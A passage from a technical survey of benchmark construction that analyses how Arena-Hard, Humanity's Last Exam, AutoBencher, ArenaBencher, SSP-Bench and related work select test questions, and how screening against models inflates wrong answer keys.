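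Nobody measured the discrimination of individual prompts, so the pipeline depends on a model's ratings. Those ratings were more useful here than in the studies of exam questions, where models could hardly predict discrimination. Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score and used them to compare pairs of stronger and weaker models, such as GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-Chat. The stronger model's advantage grew as the score rose. The task was probably easier because the prompts varied so much. A model can distinguish a greeting from a programming problem more easily than it can identify which of two competent exam questions separates students better.

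### Separability with confidence intervals

Li and colleagues measured the finished benchmark's separability, which is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They resampled each model's results 100 times (bootstrapping) and used the spread of the resulting scores to estimate its interval. Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 pairs formed by 20 models, a separability of 87.4%.

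Separability does not depend on which model ranks higher, so the researchers also compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on people's votes. Their agreement measure gives a pair of models 1 point if both rankings confidently separate them in the same order, -1 if in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking cannot confidently separate them. The table compares Arena-Hard with two older benchmarks that also use a model as judge.

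| Measure | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 160 | 800 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 22.6% | 83.2% |
| Confident agreement with Chatbot Arena | 90.9% | 26.6% | 82.5% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

MT-Bench put the models in nearly the right order, but its intervals were so wide that most neighbouring models overlapped. A rank correlation does not measure this overlap. The description of the agreement figures needs a small correction. If pairs that a benchmark cannot separate scored 0, its agreement could never exceed its separability, but it does for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The researchers probably averaged over only the pairs that Chatbot Arena separates.

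The contrast with MT-Bench also exaggerates the value of the filter. MT-Bench has 160 prompts to Arena-Hard's 500, which would make its confidence intervals about 1.8 times as wide even with equally good prompts, and the two benchmarks score answers differently. A fairer comparison is with 500 random Chatbot Arena prompts, scored in the same way as Arena-Hard. In this test the judge compared each pair of answers in only one order, which lowered Arena-Hard's own figures a little.

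| Measure | Arena-Hard | Random sample 1 | Random sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 80.5% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Confident agreement with Chatbot Arena | 84.2% | 57.5% | 66.1% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The random prompts separated almost as many pairs of models as the filtered ones, but often in a different order from the human ranking. Filtering therefore improved agreement with the human ranking much more than it improved separability. Similarly, filtering prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, raised separability from 76% to 87% and the rank correlation from 0.46 to 0.92. A reward for separability alone would have missed most of the improvement, and other researchers have made separability an explicit goal when searching for questions.

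The poor order is more likely due to the judge than to the random prompts, since Chatbot Arena's own ranking comes from votes on prompts of this kind. When every model can handle a prompt, the judge may have little except length and formatting to compare. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that the judge was sensitive to style.

### Changes to Arena-Hard's scoring

Arena-Hard has GPT-4-Turbo compare each of a model's answers with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, and give a preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges can favor whichever answer comes first. A statistical model then turns the 1,000 judgments into a score.

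This rule rewarded long answers. When Li and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. They responded with "style control", which adds style to the formula for the chance that answer A beats answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ·z)))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z lists the differences in length and in the use of headings, bold text and lists, and γ holds the estimated effect of each difference on the judge. The ranking uses only the β values. With style control, the detailed version of Llama scored 39.8 and the ordinary version 41.7, so padding no longer raised the score. The style-controlled ranking reached 98.6% agreement with a version of Chatbot Arena's ranking that also controlled for style.

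A second change combined the judgments of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to reduce any tendency of a judge to favor models from its own developer. This raised separability from 87.4% to 89.5% and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.97. Neither change altered the prompts, which shows how much an item's ability to separate models can depend on the scoring rule.

These comparisons still use human preference as the standard. Users can prefer a confident but wrong answer, particularly on technical prompts they cannot check, and style control does not correct for that.

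### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

HLE has answer keys, so its scores do not depend on which answer a judge prefers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created it because leading models were already scoring above 90% on older benchmarks. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper.

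Before human reviewers saw a question, several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer it. A question requiring an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed and went to expert reviewers, who did not have to verify a whole solution if that would take more than five minutes.

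The first scores were very low, about 3% for GPT-4o and under 10% for o1, partly because the screen had removed most questions that those two models could answer. The screen also distorted comparisons with other models. A new model with the same ability as GPT-4o that succeeds on slightly different questions will score higher on HLE, because the screen did not remove the questions that it gets right and GPT-4o gets wrong.

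### Why the screen favors wrong answer keys

A question with a wrong answer key passes the screen easily. One HLE item concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. In theory the rate is 1, but the answer key gave a rate below 1 because of small numerical differences between computer operations. A model that gave the theoretically correct answer would have been marked wrong, and the question would have looked hard.

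Bayes' rule shows how much a screen like this raises the share of wrong keys:

P(wrong key | all fail) = P(all fail | wrong key) × P(wrong key) / P(all fail)

HLE's figures give a rough value for the last term, P(all fail). If 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the screen, it is about 0.19. Suppose that all the models fail a question with a wrong key 95% of the time, since a model would have to make the same mistake as the writer to match the key. The screen then multiplies the share of wrong keys by about five.

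| Wrong keys before the screen | Wrong keys after the screen |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 3% | 15% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 51% |

A contributor who makes a mistake in one out of 33 questions therefore has a mistake in about one out of seven of the questions that pass. This explains why a pool of mostly correct submissions can produce a benchmark with many errors. The calculation does not estimate HLE's final error rate, because some of the 70,000 attempts were repeated tries at the same question and expert reviewers later removed some of the faulty questions.

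The same calculation applies to questions that are ambiguous or missing information. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A writer who keeps revising a question until the models fail may succeed by making it harder or by introducing an error, and the screen treats both the same way. A model trained with reinforcement learning to defeat other models would make far more attempts than any human contributor, so it would probably produce more questions with wrong answer keys.

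### What the audits found

The organisers knew that errors had got through. Scale AI describes a "bug bounty" that ran until March 21, 2025 and paid people to report serious faults in a revised version of the test. HLE had over 3,000 questions at its release and now has 2,500.

FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, examined the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam using both AI and human experts. It concluded that about 29% had answers that published research contradicts or shows to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question. It also released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

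In reply, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across HLE, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% is lower than the earlier estimate for biology and chemistry, but the two are not directly comparable, because the earlier one was based on conflicts with published papers rather than experts' disagreement. Experts who disagree with an answer key can also be wrong. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they would keep updating.

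*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts reviewed each question, its answer and the explanation, and several models each attempted every question eight times. A strong conflict between the models' answers and the answer key could prompt another review, but the researchers did not treat the models' answers as proof. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.

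Not all of the 1,143 corrected questions had wrong answers. Many corrections changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others repaired formatting. The 689 uncertain questions include many in the humanities and engineering, where the team lacked a reliable way to decide. The scores below, which cover only questions without images, give a better idea of how much the errors mattered. The "revised" columns include only questions where the researchers changed the wording or the answer.

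| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
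| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gain on the full set is about a quarter of the gain on the revised questions, so the revised questions must make up about a quarter of the set. We can use that share to work out each model's score on the remaining questions, which is about 40% for GPT-5.2 and 24% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On the revised questions, they scored 52% and 43%. The revised questions were therefore easier for these models than the rest of the test, as expected from the Bayes argument, because a question had to be hard to pass the screen unless its key was wrong.

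Other explanations are possible. The researchers used models to suggest some repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Some questions they left unchanged are in the uncertain group and may still have wrong keys, which would lower the scores on the rest. The identical original scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking may also be a copying error.

The corrections broke that tie and changed the gaps between models, but otherwise left the order on the full test unchanged. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7 points before the corrections and by 5 afterwards, and on the revised questions it moved from third place to first. In this case, the faulty items had little effect on the overall ranking, but they made the test less precise and made the models look weaker than they were.

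Models' confidence may help to find faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their answers. On questions with faulty wording, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the questions were repaired. This is a weak signal for any single question, and it is less likely to reveal a clearly worded question with a wrong answer key, because a model can answer such a question correctly and with full confidence. For those questions, a better warning sign is several strong models independently agreeing on an answer that differs from the key.

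### Saturation

An item saturates when nearly all the models being compared pass it, and it can then no longer separate them. Since a pass rate near 0 or 1 keeps the discrimination index low, an item can be useless when it is new, become useful as models improve, and then become useless again. Once 19 of 20 models pass it, for example, its index is at most 0.1.

HLE scores have risen quickly in the early part of this cycle. Fortune (2025) reported in February that deep research, an OpenAI system that could look up information for up to half an hour, had scored a record 26.6%. The models that Zhai and colleagues tested a year later reached 40% without the corrections. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by a benchmarking firm, now lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 59.1%. These scores aren't exactly comparable because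 the test conditions differed, but the rise is far too large for those differences to explain.

At 61%, HLE as a whole is not saturated, but many of its items may be, and an average score can't show how many. A test in which every strong model passes the same 60% of items and fails the rest would not separate those models. To find the saturated items, a developer needs a response matrix, which records each model's result on each item. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published one with 19 models and 1,792 HLE items, but only 39% of its cells contain a result. This is about seven answers per item, too few to estimate how well most items separate models.

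The leading scores are already hard to separate. On its HLE leaderboard, Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, the same test Arena-Hard uses for separability. With 2,500 questions and a score near 60%, the interval extends about 1.9 points in each direction, so the intervals for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 would overlap even though their scores differ by 2.3 points. Because both models take the same test, comparing them question by question would detect smaller differences.

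Wrong keys also make a benchmark saturate below 100%. If 15% of HLE's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%. As models improve, wrong keys make up a growing share of the questions that no model has solved. Suppose that 375 of the 2,500 keys are wrong and that models fail 95% of those questions however capable they become.

| Correctly keyed questions solved by at least one model | Correctly keyed questions still unsolved | Wrong keys among all unsolved questions |
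|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,125 | 14% |
| 50% | 1,063 | 25% |
| 80% | 425 | 46% |
| 95% | 106 | 77% |

The unsolved questions in an old benchmark are therefore poor evidence of what models cannot do, and a poor guide for writing more hard questions. Before using them for either purpose, a developer should have experts solve them again without seeing the answer key.

How well a question separates models depends on which models are tested, so a developer can keep saturated questions in an item bank for comparing weaker models, such as small ones that run on a phone. A reward for writing new questions should depend on the models the developer currently needs to compare.

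## AutoBencher and SSP-Bench: searching for questions that spread scores

Once a developer has chosen which models to compare, a program can search for questions that separate them. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, AutoBencher. They expressed the properties they wanted in a benchmark as formulas, combined the formulas into one score, and had a language model look for topics that scored well. AutoBencher has GPT-4 write new questions and uses models' answers to choose among them, whereas BenchBuilder, the pipeline behind Arena-Hard, selects from prompts people have already written.

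### How AutoBencher chooses topics

AutoBencher starts with a broad subject such as history. GPT-4 proposes narrower topics, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution, and writes questions and answers on each. It uses Wikipedia articles for factual subjects and Python code that calculates the answer for mathematics. The test takers do not get this material, which Li and colleagues call privileged information. It makes the answer keys more reliable and lets GPT-4 write questions it could not answer unaided.

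A run has eight rounds. In each round GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, and a single model answers them. GPT-4 then sees that model's accuracy on every topic so far, along with an instruction to propose topics where accuracy will be low. After the last round, the full panel answers the questions and AutoBencher picks the topic with the highest score:

score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

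The whole search costs about $15.

A topic must also be salient, which for factual subjects means that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. Popularity counts only as a threshold. A topic with ten million views gets no more credit than one with 600,000, so the search is not pushed towards the most famous subjects.

Difficulty is one minus the best model's accuracy. Separability is the mean absolute deviation of the models' accuracies, which is the average distance between a model's accuracy and the panel's mean:

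separability = (|v₁ − v̄| + … + |v_M − v̄|) / M

Here v₁ to v_M are the accuracies of the M models and v̄ is their mean. Li and colleagues included this term because a small change in the questions can swap the ranks of two models whose accuracies are nearly equal.

Novelty measures how badly existing tests predict the results on the new topic. A linear regression predicts each model's accuracy on the topic from its accuracies on the existing tests, and then:

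novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracies

Suppose four models have taken one existing test, and the search has found three topics.

| | Existing test | Topic X | Topic Y | Topic Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Model 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Separability | | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
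| Difficulty | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Novelty | | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

On topic X, the mean accuracy is 0.5 and the models are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 away from it, which gives a separability of 0.15. Topic Y reverses the order of the models but gets the same score as X. Its novelty is zero because a regression with a negative slope predicts the reversed order perfectly. Topic Z scores highest because its results are unrelated to the existing test. It would get the same score whether it exposed real gaps in what models 1 and 3 know or many of its answer keys were wrong.

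### What AutoBencher found

Li and colleagues compared AutoBencher's questions with human-made benchmarks, mostly subjects from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice academic questions. Each cell below gives the figure for the human benchmark first and AutoBencher second.

| Subject | Novelty | Separability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05, 0.39 | 0.031, 0.042 | 0.10, 0.44 |
| Economics | 0.13, 0.43 | 0.011, 0.026 | 0.06, 0.32 |
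| Science | 0.22, 0.39 | 0.020, 0.031 | 0.40, 0.48 |
| Mathematics | 0.24, 0.84 | 0.178, 0.122 | 0.39, 0.51 |

In history, the best model's accuracy fell from 90% to 56%, while the average distance from the mean rose only from 3.1 to 4.2 points. In mathematics, separability fell, although Li and colleagues say the gains hold in every subject. Separability may have improved so little because the eight rounds of search favour topics on which one model does poorly, and separability is used only in the final choice among at most 40 topics.

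The novel rankings were the most striking result at the time. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on the existing economics tests but ranked 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, an open model, went from 8th to 2nd. Such a result can reveal a gap that a broad test misses, so novelty is worth looking for when exploring what models know.

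Rewarding a question writer for novelty is riskier, because faulty questions can also change a ranking. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions, and in about 7% of those on history and science. One published example is a question about what happened to ammonoids, an extinct group of shelled sea animals, during the Permian extinction. The answer key describes a selective extinction 10 million years before the main event, so a model that answers the question as written could be marked wrong. Gemini Pro dropped seven places on this topic. One bad question doesn't explain that drop, but a reward for novelty gives the writer no reason to avoid such questions.

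*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses AutoBencher's formulas for difficulty and separability to compare generated benchmarks in machine learning and finance with older ones.

### ArenaBencher

A search guided by one model's failures may find weaknesses that only that model has. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) instead rewrites existing items and tests them on several models. For each item, GPT-4o describes the skill being tested, writes five new versions and checks their answers. Three models drawn from a pool of six then attempt each version. ArenaBencher keeps the versions with the highest average loss, a measure of how badly the models do, and shows them to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. After three rounds, the version with the highest loss replaces the original.

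| Benchmark | Difficulty before | Difficulty after | Separability before | Separability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 41.4 | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.4 | 47.0 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Harmful Behaviors | 5.2 | 24.2 | 17.1 | 14.5 |

The figures are percentages calculated with AutoBencher's formulas. All three benchmarks became much harder and separated the models less well, although Liu and colleagues list better separability among the benefits of the method. The selection rule makes this outcome likely, because a version that every model fails has the highest loss and cannot separate the models. Liu and colleagues also wanted the benchmark to be "fair", with failures spread evenly across the models. Their fairness formula simplifies to 100 minus separability, so no rewrite can improve both.

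Three annotators checked 100 of the rewritten GSM8K problems and judged 96 valid. In one invalid rewrite, GPT-4o had left out a time limit needed to solve the problem. Nobody could solve it, so a rule that rewards questions for getting wrong answers would score it highly.

### SSP-Bench

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) made spread the main objective and measured it for each item instead of each topic. Its system writes tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, comply with harmless ones, avoid false statements and protect personal data. The separability of an item is the variance of its scores, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models in the panel that pass. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of them pass.

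A language model writes candidate items from outside sources, such as Wikipedia or a database of real AI incidents. Automatic checks remove items that are off topic, poorly written or not supported by the source. A steering panel of three small models, one of the system's three separate panels, answers the remaining items, and the writing model uses the results to make the next batch harder or easier. Items for the privacy test are made without this loop, by filling fixed templates with invented personal data.

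A second panel, of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, then answers every candidate. The system picks items one at a time using a weighted sum of separability, difficulty, and how much the item differs in meaning from those already picked and from existing tests. Separability has the largest weight, 5. Deniz and colleagues call the difference from existing tests "novelty", but it doesn't reward an unexpected ranking, as AutoBencher's novelty does. Finally, a third panel, whose answers were not used to choose the items, takes the finished test and is ranked. This panel includes newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

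Difficulty here is the failure rate, 1 − p. If its weight is 1, these two terms add up to 1 + 4p − 5p², which is highest at a pass rate of 0.4. An item that no model passes then gets as much credit as one that 80% of models pass, even though the first may be broken.

Deniz and colleagues treat validity, discrimination and stability as separate requirements, because a high value on one cannot make up for a low value on another. For validity, they rely on the outside sources and automatic checks, and for two of the tests they also had annotators review 200 items each. They define discrimination for a whole test as the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than one percentage point. Stability is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the average Kendall's tau between rankings from three independent runs, so unrelated rankings would give 0.5. The quality score Q is the harmonic mean of discrimination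 and stability, so it is close to zero if either of them is close to zero.

| Test | Score range, existing tests | Score range, SSP-Bench | Discrimination | Stability | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14.1 | 47.7 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| False statements | 50.7 | 46.5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 27.4 | 32.2 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Privacy | 42.7 | 47.3 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

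The safety test spread the models out most compared with the existing tests, but its ranking had no correlation with theirs (τ = −0.02). Deniz and colleagues traced this to the existing leaderboard, which averaged seven tests of refusing harmful requests with two tests of whether a model's output contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation was 0.67. The old average mixed two traits, a validity problem that can't be detected by measuring discrimination or stability.

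All the models in the main comparison except the smallest scored between 86% and 93% on false statements. The items were chosen to separate the older and mostly smaller models on the second panel, and they separated the leading models much less.

It is also unclear how much the formula p(1 − p) contributed. On safety items, the average Q was 0.896 for random selections from the same pool, 0.947 for selection by difficulty alone, and 0.954 for the full method. On false statements, the figures were 0.835, 0.861 and 0.863. Most models probably passed most of the candidate items, so choosing harder ones would also move the pass rate towards one half.

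### Spread without direction

As the eight-model example showed, p(1 − p) can be the same for a good item, an uninformative one and a reversed one. Deniz and colleagues defend the formula as the core of Fisher information. Fisher information does contain P(1 − P), but there P is the chance that a test taker of one given ability passes the item, while p is the share of a mixed-ability panel that passes it.

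AutoBencher's measure has the same flaw when a whole topic is reversed, but it handles a few bad items better. Suppose a share r of the items in a topic are reversed like item C and the rest are good like item A. The top four models score 1 − r and the bottom four score r, so the separability is |1 − 2r|/2.

| Share of reversed items | AutoBencher's separability | Average p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
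| 0% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A few reversed items lower AutoBencher's separability because they cancel out good ones, but a topic made entirely of reversed items looks perfect on that measure. SSP-Bench's Q has the same weakness, because a test that ranked the models in exactly the wrong order on every run could still have perfect stability and discrimination. So does a reward for splitting two solvers, unless the rule specifies which solver should pass.

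Ignoring direction is less harmful when the aim is to shorten an existing test. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, select the items on which models disagree most and argue that this is the best rule for choosing items one by one. Methods of this kind usually train a second model to predict the full test score from the selected items. A reversed item can help because the predictor can learn to lower its predicted score when a model passes that item. For a newly written item, there is no trusted full score to predict, so its direction has to be determined another way.

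### Comparing models within a family

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, take the direction from the size of the models. Developers often release a family of similar models in several sizes, and the larger ones are usually more capable. If a larger model fails an item that a smaller one in the same family passes, Qian and colleagues count an inversion. They turn the inversion rate, the number of inversions divided by the number of comparisons, into a score:

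family score = exp(−12 × inversion rate)

The score is called Capability Alignment Deviation, although higher is better, and it is 1 when there are no inversions. With 11 models from four families, each item had ten comparisons. One inversion out of ten lowers an item's score to 0.30, and two lower it to 0.09. Filtering at a threshold of 0.40 kept 58% of the items, so about two in five had at least one inversion. A threshold of 0.15, which allows one inversion, kept 84%.

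Qian and colleagues compared several ways of choosing items from 15 benchmarks. For each method, the table shows how closely the model ranking matches the ranking from all items, how stable the ranking is when items are resampled, and how widely the models' scores are spread.

| Items chosen | Agreement | Stability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Largest spread | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
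| High family score | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| High family score and large spread | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| All items | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The medium-difficulty rule is close to choosing by p(1 − p). Combining the family check with spread raised stability from about 0.5 to 0.69 while barely reducing spread, which is good evidence that the check removes noisy items. Some of the gain may come from using the same models to choose the items and then to be ranked by them. The family score needs to be combined with a measure of spread because an item that every model passes or fails has no inversions. Of the 15 benchmarks, ARC, a set of school science questions, had the highest family score (0.87) and the lowest spread (0.11).

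The check catches reversed items only when the reversal happens inside a family. We can see this by dividing the eight models in the earlier example into two families of four.

| Item | Discrimination index | Family score, models 1–4 and 5–8 | Family score, odd and even models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (uninformative) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C (reversed) | −1 | 1 | 0.0003 |

If the four strongest models form one family and the four weakest form the other, item C gets a perfect score. Every model in the weak family passes it and every model in the strong family fails it, so there are no inversions within either family. This could happen if a whole family tends to give the answer that a wrong key marks as correct. The check also cannot use a model whose family has no other sizes, which excludes some of the leading commercial models.

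Filtering by family score can also remove good items, because larger models are sometimes worse. On SSP-Bench's safety test, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 responded safely to 93.8% of the harmful requests, and the 27-billion-parameter version to 85.5%. The small model must therefore have passed, and the large one failed, on at least 8.3% of the items. For that pair, the family score cannot exceed 0.37, and Qian and colleagues treat values below 0.4 as a sign of significant quality problems. Yet the items seem to reveal a real fault in the larger model. Deniz and colleagues read answers to a separate set of harmful requests and found that it often gave an ethical disclaimer and then complied in full. A developer who removed the items that only the smaller model passed would hide this behavior.

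Luck can cause inversions as well. *STEM* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter rule to eight Qwen3 models, accepting an item only if every model below some size fails it and every larger one passes. About 13% of GSM8K's items broke this pattern, compared with 66% of GPQA's. Hu and colleagues suspect that smaller models had memorised some of the answers. But GPQA's questions have four options, and if all eight models guessed at random, about 85% of items would break the pattern anyway. Lucky guesses are rare on GSM8K because models must give a number rather than choose an option.

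### Checking direction without families

A developer can check direction across the whole panel with the point-biserial correlation. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, tested this and two related statistics on 997 GSM8K items, 88 of which earlier reviewers had marked as invalid. All three found the invalid items faster than a method that uses the variance of the models' answers and ignores direction. When Truong and colleagues extended the approach to nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the items it flagged.

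Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compare items in pairs instead. They measure how well success on one item predicts success on another, allowing only relationships in which doing better on the first never predicts doing worse on the second. An item's average over many pairs shows how well it fits with the others. When success on one right-or-wrong item predicts failure on another, their formula gives the pair a value of zero, the same as an unrelated pair. The formula can therefore flag a reversed item as suspicious but cannot distinguish it from an uninformative one.

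Both methods assume that most of the other items are sound, which is reasonable for GSM8K but not for a batch of new questions from a writer in training. A safer approach is to correlate each new item with the panel's scores on a separate set of questions that experts have already checked.

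## BenchBench: language models compared as test writers

A developer who trains a question writer has to judge the writer as well as its individual items. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several language models write tests to the same specification and gave all the tests to the same panel. They compared the writers on how many of their items were broken and how well the rest discriminated between test takers.

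Three other projects are also called BenchBench. Two are software packages for examining existing benchmarks. The one presented in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024) measures how easily irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models, alter a ranking. The third project is an informal contest between question writers on the blog Strange Loop Canon.

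### How the models wrote and took the tests

Zheng and colleagues began with four existing benchmarks, which cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want). They summarised each in a "domain card" that lists its topics, typical terms, a few sample questions, and any requirements about language or images. Counting separate versions for English and Chinese, and for prompts with and without visual material, there were nine variants.

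In the second stage, each writer received a card and a set of quotas for topics, question formats and difficulty levels, which ranged from simple recall (level 1) to long chains of reasoning (level 5). Another quota set the share of "adversarial" items, which the prompt described as harder or edge-case questions that are still precise and unambiguous. After each batch, a program checked which quotas were unfilled and requested more items. Without quotas, a writer could improve its results by sticking to the formats and topics it handles best.

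A panel of ten models, or twelve for computer science in English, then answered the items. A program scored the answers that it could compare directly with the key. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the rest, about 22%, against a reference answer. Another model judged the quality of some of the items. It used the question, the key and a sample of the panel's answers to decide whether each item was sound, badly posed, ambiguous or wrongly keyed.

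The writers produced 16,669 items, and Zheng and colleagues kept 14,893 of them. The broken rate is the share they dropped, which includes items with wrong keys, formatting faults, or answers that nobody could score.

### Results for six writers

Six models wrote tests for all nine variants. The correlations below are point-biserial and cover only the kept items that a program could score.

| Writer | Broken rate | Average correlation | Items with a negative correlation | Average pass rate |
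|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 0.826 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 0.812 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 0.857 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 0.808 |

GPT-5 mini had the fewest broken items and the highest discrimination. The other five had similar discrimination, but their rates of broken items varied widely. All six wrote fairly easy tests, which may partly explain the low correlations. The published counts of kept items for these writers total 5,137, about a third of the full collection, so the table may not fully cover every variant.

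The order also depended on the subject and language. Qwen3-Next came last overall but first in computer science in Chinese, with an average correlation of 0.434 and 5.0% of its items broken. Llama 4 Maverick came second of eight writers in computer science in English, with 6.4% of its items broken, but last of six in Chinese, with 23.9% broken. Developers should therefore test a writer in the subject and language they will use it for.

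### Broken items and discrimination

Across the six writers, the correlation between broken rate and average discrimination was about -0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their items are faulty or ambiguous, and that these faults lower discrimination by adding noise.

Six points are very weak evidence for this. With so few observations, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of -0.62 runs from about -0.95 to 0.38, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation shrinks to -0.15. Zheng and colleagues also published figures for three individual variants. The correlation calculated from those figures is -0.56 for computer science in Chinese, -0.54 for medicine with visual prompts, and 0.04 for computer science in English, the variant with the most writers.

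Average discrimination covers only kept items, so the dropped items cannot have lowered it directly. The explanation works only if writers with many detected faults also have many undetected ones. That is plausible, but writers with high broken rates did not have harder kept items than other writers. Doubao, for example, had the second-highest broken rate and the easiest items.

The counts of individual items better support the idea that hard-looking items are often faulty, since items the writer rated as more difficult were more likely to be dropped.

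| Difficulty stated by the writer | Items written | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2,272 | 4.3% |
| Level 2 | 4,072 | 6.2% |
| Level 3 | 5,350 | 10.6% |
| Level 4 | 3,421 | 16.0% |
| Level 5 | 1,554 | 19.9% |

Some of this rise may come from the format, if the writers used open formats more often for hard questions. Only 6% of multiple-choice items with a single answer failed the checks, compared with 15% of open-ended items and 24% of items that required a structured answer such as a table.

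The quality judge may also mistake a hard question for a faulty one. When most of the sample answers disagree with the key, the key may be wrong, or the question may be too hard for those models. A judge that cannot solve the question has little basis for deciding which.

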